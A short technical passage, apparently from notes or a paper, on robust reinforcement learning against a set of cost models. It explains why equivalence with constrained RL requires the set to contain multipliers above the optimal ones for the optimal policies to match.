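One could also train against the worst cost model in a set of plausible ones. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a framework for this and treats constrained reinforcement learning as the special case in which the set contains possible multipliers. It calls the robust and constrained problems equivalent if the set includes an optimal multiplier vector. This condition ensures that the two problems have the same optimal value, but not the same optimal policies. If the set contains only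 the optimal multipliers for the robot example, the condition is met, but every policy has the same value. For the policies to match, the set must also include larger multipliers, just as a fixed penalty must be above λ\*.
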